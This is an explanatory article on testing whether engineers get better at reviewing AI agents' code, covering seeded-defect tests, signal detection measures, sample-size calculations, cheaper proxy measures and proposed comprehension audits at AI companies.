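A test that contains only flawed changes would give full marks to a reviewer who rejects everything. In Mahmud's benchmark, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the faulty designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, compared with 1.8% for Haiku.

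The test therefore also needs correct code changes, and some of them should look suspicious. For example, a correct version of the exchange-rate function could catch only a timeout, retry once, and let a second failure stop the program. A reviewer who objects to every `except` would raise a false alarm.

Reviewers must not be able to tell planted flawed changes from sound ones by anything except the code. Airports have this problem with threat image projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to measure how many the screeners catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and 34% looked unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to spot fake images instead of weapons. In code, a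 missing issue link, an odd commit date or an unusually short description might give away a planted change. The same agent should write the flawed and sound changes, with descriptions in its normal style. Whoever marks the answers should not know which reviewers did the practice sessions.

Reviewers would behave most naturally if the planted changes appeared in their ordinary queue, as the images do at airports, but a flaw they missed might reach customers. A separate copy of the repository that cannot deploy code is much safer. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on such a copy, with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. A team that uses its live queue anyway should get the engineers' agreement first and have the server block every planted change from merging, whatever the reviewers decide.

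### Scoring the answers

The hit rate is the share of flawed changes in which the reviewer finds the flaw. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes in which the reviewer reports a flaw. A hit should count only if the reviewer names the actual flaw. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs in Mahmud's benchmark but explained the fault correctly in only 41%.

Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will score more hits and more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell flawed code from sound code. It assumes that each change gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and for sound changes, in standard deviations:

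d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For a reviewer with 60% hits and 20% false alarms:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

A reviewer who can't tell flawed code from sound code has a d′ of 0. Suppose a reviewer starts with 60% hits and 20% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, and after two months of sessions has 80% hits and 40% false alarms. The hit rate has risen by 20 points, but d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), still about 1.1. By this measure, the reviewer has become more suspicious but no better at telling flawed code from sound code.

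That conclusion depends on an assumption that suspicion varies equally for flawed and sound changes. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that it fails for airport screeners. When the researchers told 31 screeners to flag bags more freely, d′ fell, although their ability presumably had not changed. A related index, dₐ, stayed constant:

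dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

The researchers recommend reporting dₐ with s = 0.5 alongside d′. For the reviewer above, dₐ rises from 0.85 to 1.22, which looks like a real improvement. The difference may arise because prohibited items vary in how hard they are to spot. Bugs surely do too, but nobody seems to have worked out the right value of s for code review. If d′ and dₐ disagree, the team can't tell whether its reviewers got better or only became more suspicious.

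### How many readings the test needs

Developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues found about half of the planted issues. Suppose a team wants to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of flaw readings (one reviewer reading one flawed change) that each condition needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

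The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the rise if it is real.

The formula assumes that every reading is independent, but a good reviewer tends to find many flaws and a weak one few. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) sets out the correction for software experiments, which is to multiply the number of readings by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flaws each reviewer reads and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's answers. If each reviewer reads 20 flaws and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the test needs about 750 readings per condition. That means 38 reviewers who did the sessions and 38 who didn't.

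A team of ten, with five reviewers in each condition, would produce 100 readings per condition. That is enough to detect a rise from 50% to about 76%, which is far more than anyone should expect from a few hours of practice. Adding more flaws has limited benefit, because even an unlimited number would make each reviewer equivalent to only 1/ρ, or 20, independent readings.

The obvious solution is to pool teams. Each team should still split its own engineers at random, so that differences between teams don't distort the comparison. Another option is a crossover design, in which everyone works one period with sessions and one without, half in each order, and takes a test after each period. This compares people with themselves, so lasting differences between reviewers mostly cancel out. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect for this arrangement,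 which becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη if each reviewer counts as a group, where η is the correlation between a reviewer's answers in different periods. If η is 0.04, the design effect falls to 1.15, and 23 reviewers are enough to detect a rise to 60%.

| Who takes part | Flaw readings per condition | Smallest rise from 50% that the test would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| One team of ten, five in each group | 100 | to about 76% |
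| One team of ten, crossover | 200 | to about 65% |
| Four teams of ten, 20 in each group | 400 | to about 64% |
| Eight teams of ten, 40 in each group | 800 | to about 60% |
| Four teams of ten, crossover | 800 | to about 58% |

A crossover works well when a treatment's effect wears off, but skill gained from practice might last. Engineers who practised first would then carry some of what they learned into the period without sessions, and the test would understate the benefit. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) reviewed 67 such experiments and found that only about 3% of the analyses modelled this carryover. The alternative is a stepped-wedge design, in which engineers start the sessions at different, randomly assigned times and nobody has to stop, but it needs more rounds of testing.

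The calculations also treat each flaw as typical. If ten people read the same 20 flaws, the team has 200 readings but only 20 flaws, and two or three unusually easy ones could change the result. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports a planted-defect result that no longer held once the researchers accounted for this kind of grouping. They had used only eight cases, and even five improvements out of five would not have met the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.0625).

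The tests take a lot of time too. Reviewers in the four-week plan get nine minutes for each prepared change, so 20 flawed and 20 sound changes take six hours. A crossover for ten engineers would need 120 hours for its two tests, more than the 106 hours they would spend on the plan itself. That is hard to justify for a single team, but a company with several teams could run the crossover once and apply the result to all of them.

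### How the test can mislead

Reviewers find more flaws when they know what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them professional developers, a change with two planted security flaws. One flaw wrote a user's password to an error log, and the other used MD5, an outdated way to scramble passwords. Among reviewers with no special instructions, 3% found the password leak and 21% found the MD5 problem. Among those asked to focus on security, 46% and 61% did. Adding a security checklist made no further difference.

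A seeded-defect test gives everyone a similar instruction, so it measures what reviewers can do when they are alert. It helps show whether practice sessions build programming skill, but not whether someone skims the fourth agent pull request of the afternoon. A session that improves only alertness might therefore appear useless.

Half of the changes in the test contain a flaw, but real queues probably contain far fewer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that people reading breast scans missed cancers when 1% of the scans contained one, although they found the same cancers when half did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) says experiments consistently find that rarity makes people less willing to report a target but hardly changes their ability to distinguish it from other items. If that holds for code, d′, which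 measures that ability, should carry over to daily work better than the hit rate does. Putting a flaw in only one change in ten would be more realistic, but a reviewer would then need 30 hours to read 20 flawed changes.

Taking the test may also make people better reviewers. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students missed fewer Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained one and told them afterwards where it was. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the extra displays mainly helped people find the kind that appeared in them more often. Everyone in a comparison therefore has to take the same tests, or the team may mistake the effect of testing for the effect of the practice sessions.

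This result also suggests that planting flaws and giving reviewers feedback might replace some of the sessions, at least for the kinds of flaw the team plants. The evidence is mixed, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

The four-week plan includes practice on prepared changes, so engineers who follow it will know the test format better than those who don't. Giving everyone a few practice items before the test would reduce that advantage. Reviewers also remember flaws, as the fault-finding study by Oertel and colleagues showed, so a second test needs new flaws. Since no two sets are equally hard, half of the reviewers should get set A first and the other half set B.

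Engineers who volunteer for AI-free sessions may already enjoy working by hand, and METR's trials lost many developers who didn't. Splitting the volunteers at random makes the comparison fair, but the result may not apply to colleagues who would have to be talked into the sessions. The team should also count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who skipped their sessions, because otherwise it would compare the keenest engineers with everyone else.

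Finally, a set of test flaws goes out of date. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that models from different companies leave different faults in Python code. A DeepSeek model often wrote classes with too little in them, while a Qwen model often reused names that already had a meaning elsewhere. Improvement on last year's flaws may therefore be weak evidence of skill at reviewing this year's agent. The team should replace some of the flaws whenever it changes models, and compare only reviewers who took the same version of the test.

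### Cheaper measures

Most teams already have records of **escaped defects**, bugs found after a change is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who traced bugs back to the commits that introduced them, found no such excess, so the result depends on how defects are counted.

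Escaped defects are the outcome the team cares about, but they are too rare to show a modest effect quickly. Suppose 5% of changes need a later fix, and practice sessions cut that to 4%. By the same formula, detecting that drop takes about 6,700 reviews per condition. Five engineers who each do 20 reviews a week would need more than a year, and by then the agents would have changed. A drop from 5% to 2.5% would be detectable in about nine weeks, before any correction for differences between reviewers.

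**Timed unaided debugging** measures whether an engineer finds the right cause of closed bugs and how long it takes. It takes under an hour per person and shows whether the sessions improve diagnosis. But the sessions train this same skill, so engineers could get faster at debugging without catching more flaws in review.

**Explaining a merged change from memory** takes about ten minutes. A colleague picks a change that the engineer approved last week and asks what it does, what happens when it fails and what other code depends on it. This measures code understanding, and the engineer can't prepare for it by practising puzzles. Comparisons should use changes of similar size, because Balepur and colleagues found that students understood an agent's program better when it had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments.

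None of these measures can replace the seeded-defect test, because nobody has shown that engineers who score better on them find more flaws. They are still worth recording, because a team that sees no improvement in debugging after three months of sessions has little reason to expect one in reviewing.

### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a much more formal version of the explanation from memory. They designed it for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where agents write most of the code and staff may lose track of what their systems do.

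Independent auditors choose a piece of work, which can cover many pull requests, and study it without telling the staff responsible. They call those staff to a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the staff explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it fails. The staff can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. The auditors expect deep knowledge of the design, the code and the process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can. It is enough for one person in the room to be able to answer each question.

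The work passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff have closed the gap. The staff can appeal, and the result must not count against them in performance reviews.

An invented example in the paper shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built a system that tests versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team lead describes the design well and says the ranking leaves out any test run that stops early. The auditors ask to see where this happens, and a colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody in the room knows whether one ever has. The team fails, although every pull request was reviewed and all the automated checks passed.

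If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance, and if f is 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of that size, which nobody has run yet, would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect ignorance.

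Audits might also change how people review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

To show that human attention is declining, they analysed public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They could trace AI use in about 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. The table covers merged pull requests. The "high-volume accounts" are 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, whether or not they used AI.

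| | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Traceable AI use | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The share of pull requests that get a human review has fallen sharply only for the high-volume accounts. For changes with traceable AI use, the share was 71% in both October 2025 and June 2026. That is lower than the share for other changes, but the gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of regular contributors, so it may reflect which projects use AI rather than how people treat AI code.

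Comments per line have fallen sharply, including on code with no trace of AI. Much of the fall comes from larger changes. The published figures imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 without traceable AI use and 770 with it by June 2026. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1, with or without traceable AI use. Some of the missing comments may be small points that AI reviewers now raise first, and a reviewer can read carefully without commenting. In contrast to the fall in comments, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

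A software team could borrow this idea without embedded auditors. Each week, one engineer could pick a merged agent change at random and spend 15 minutes asking whoever approved it how it works, following up on every confident answer. If one in ten merged changes were ones that nobody understood, the team would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them within 22 weeks.
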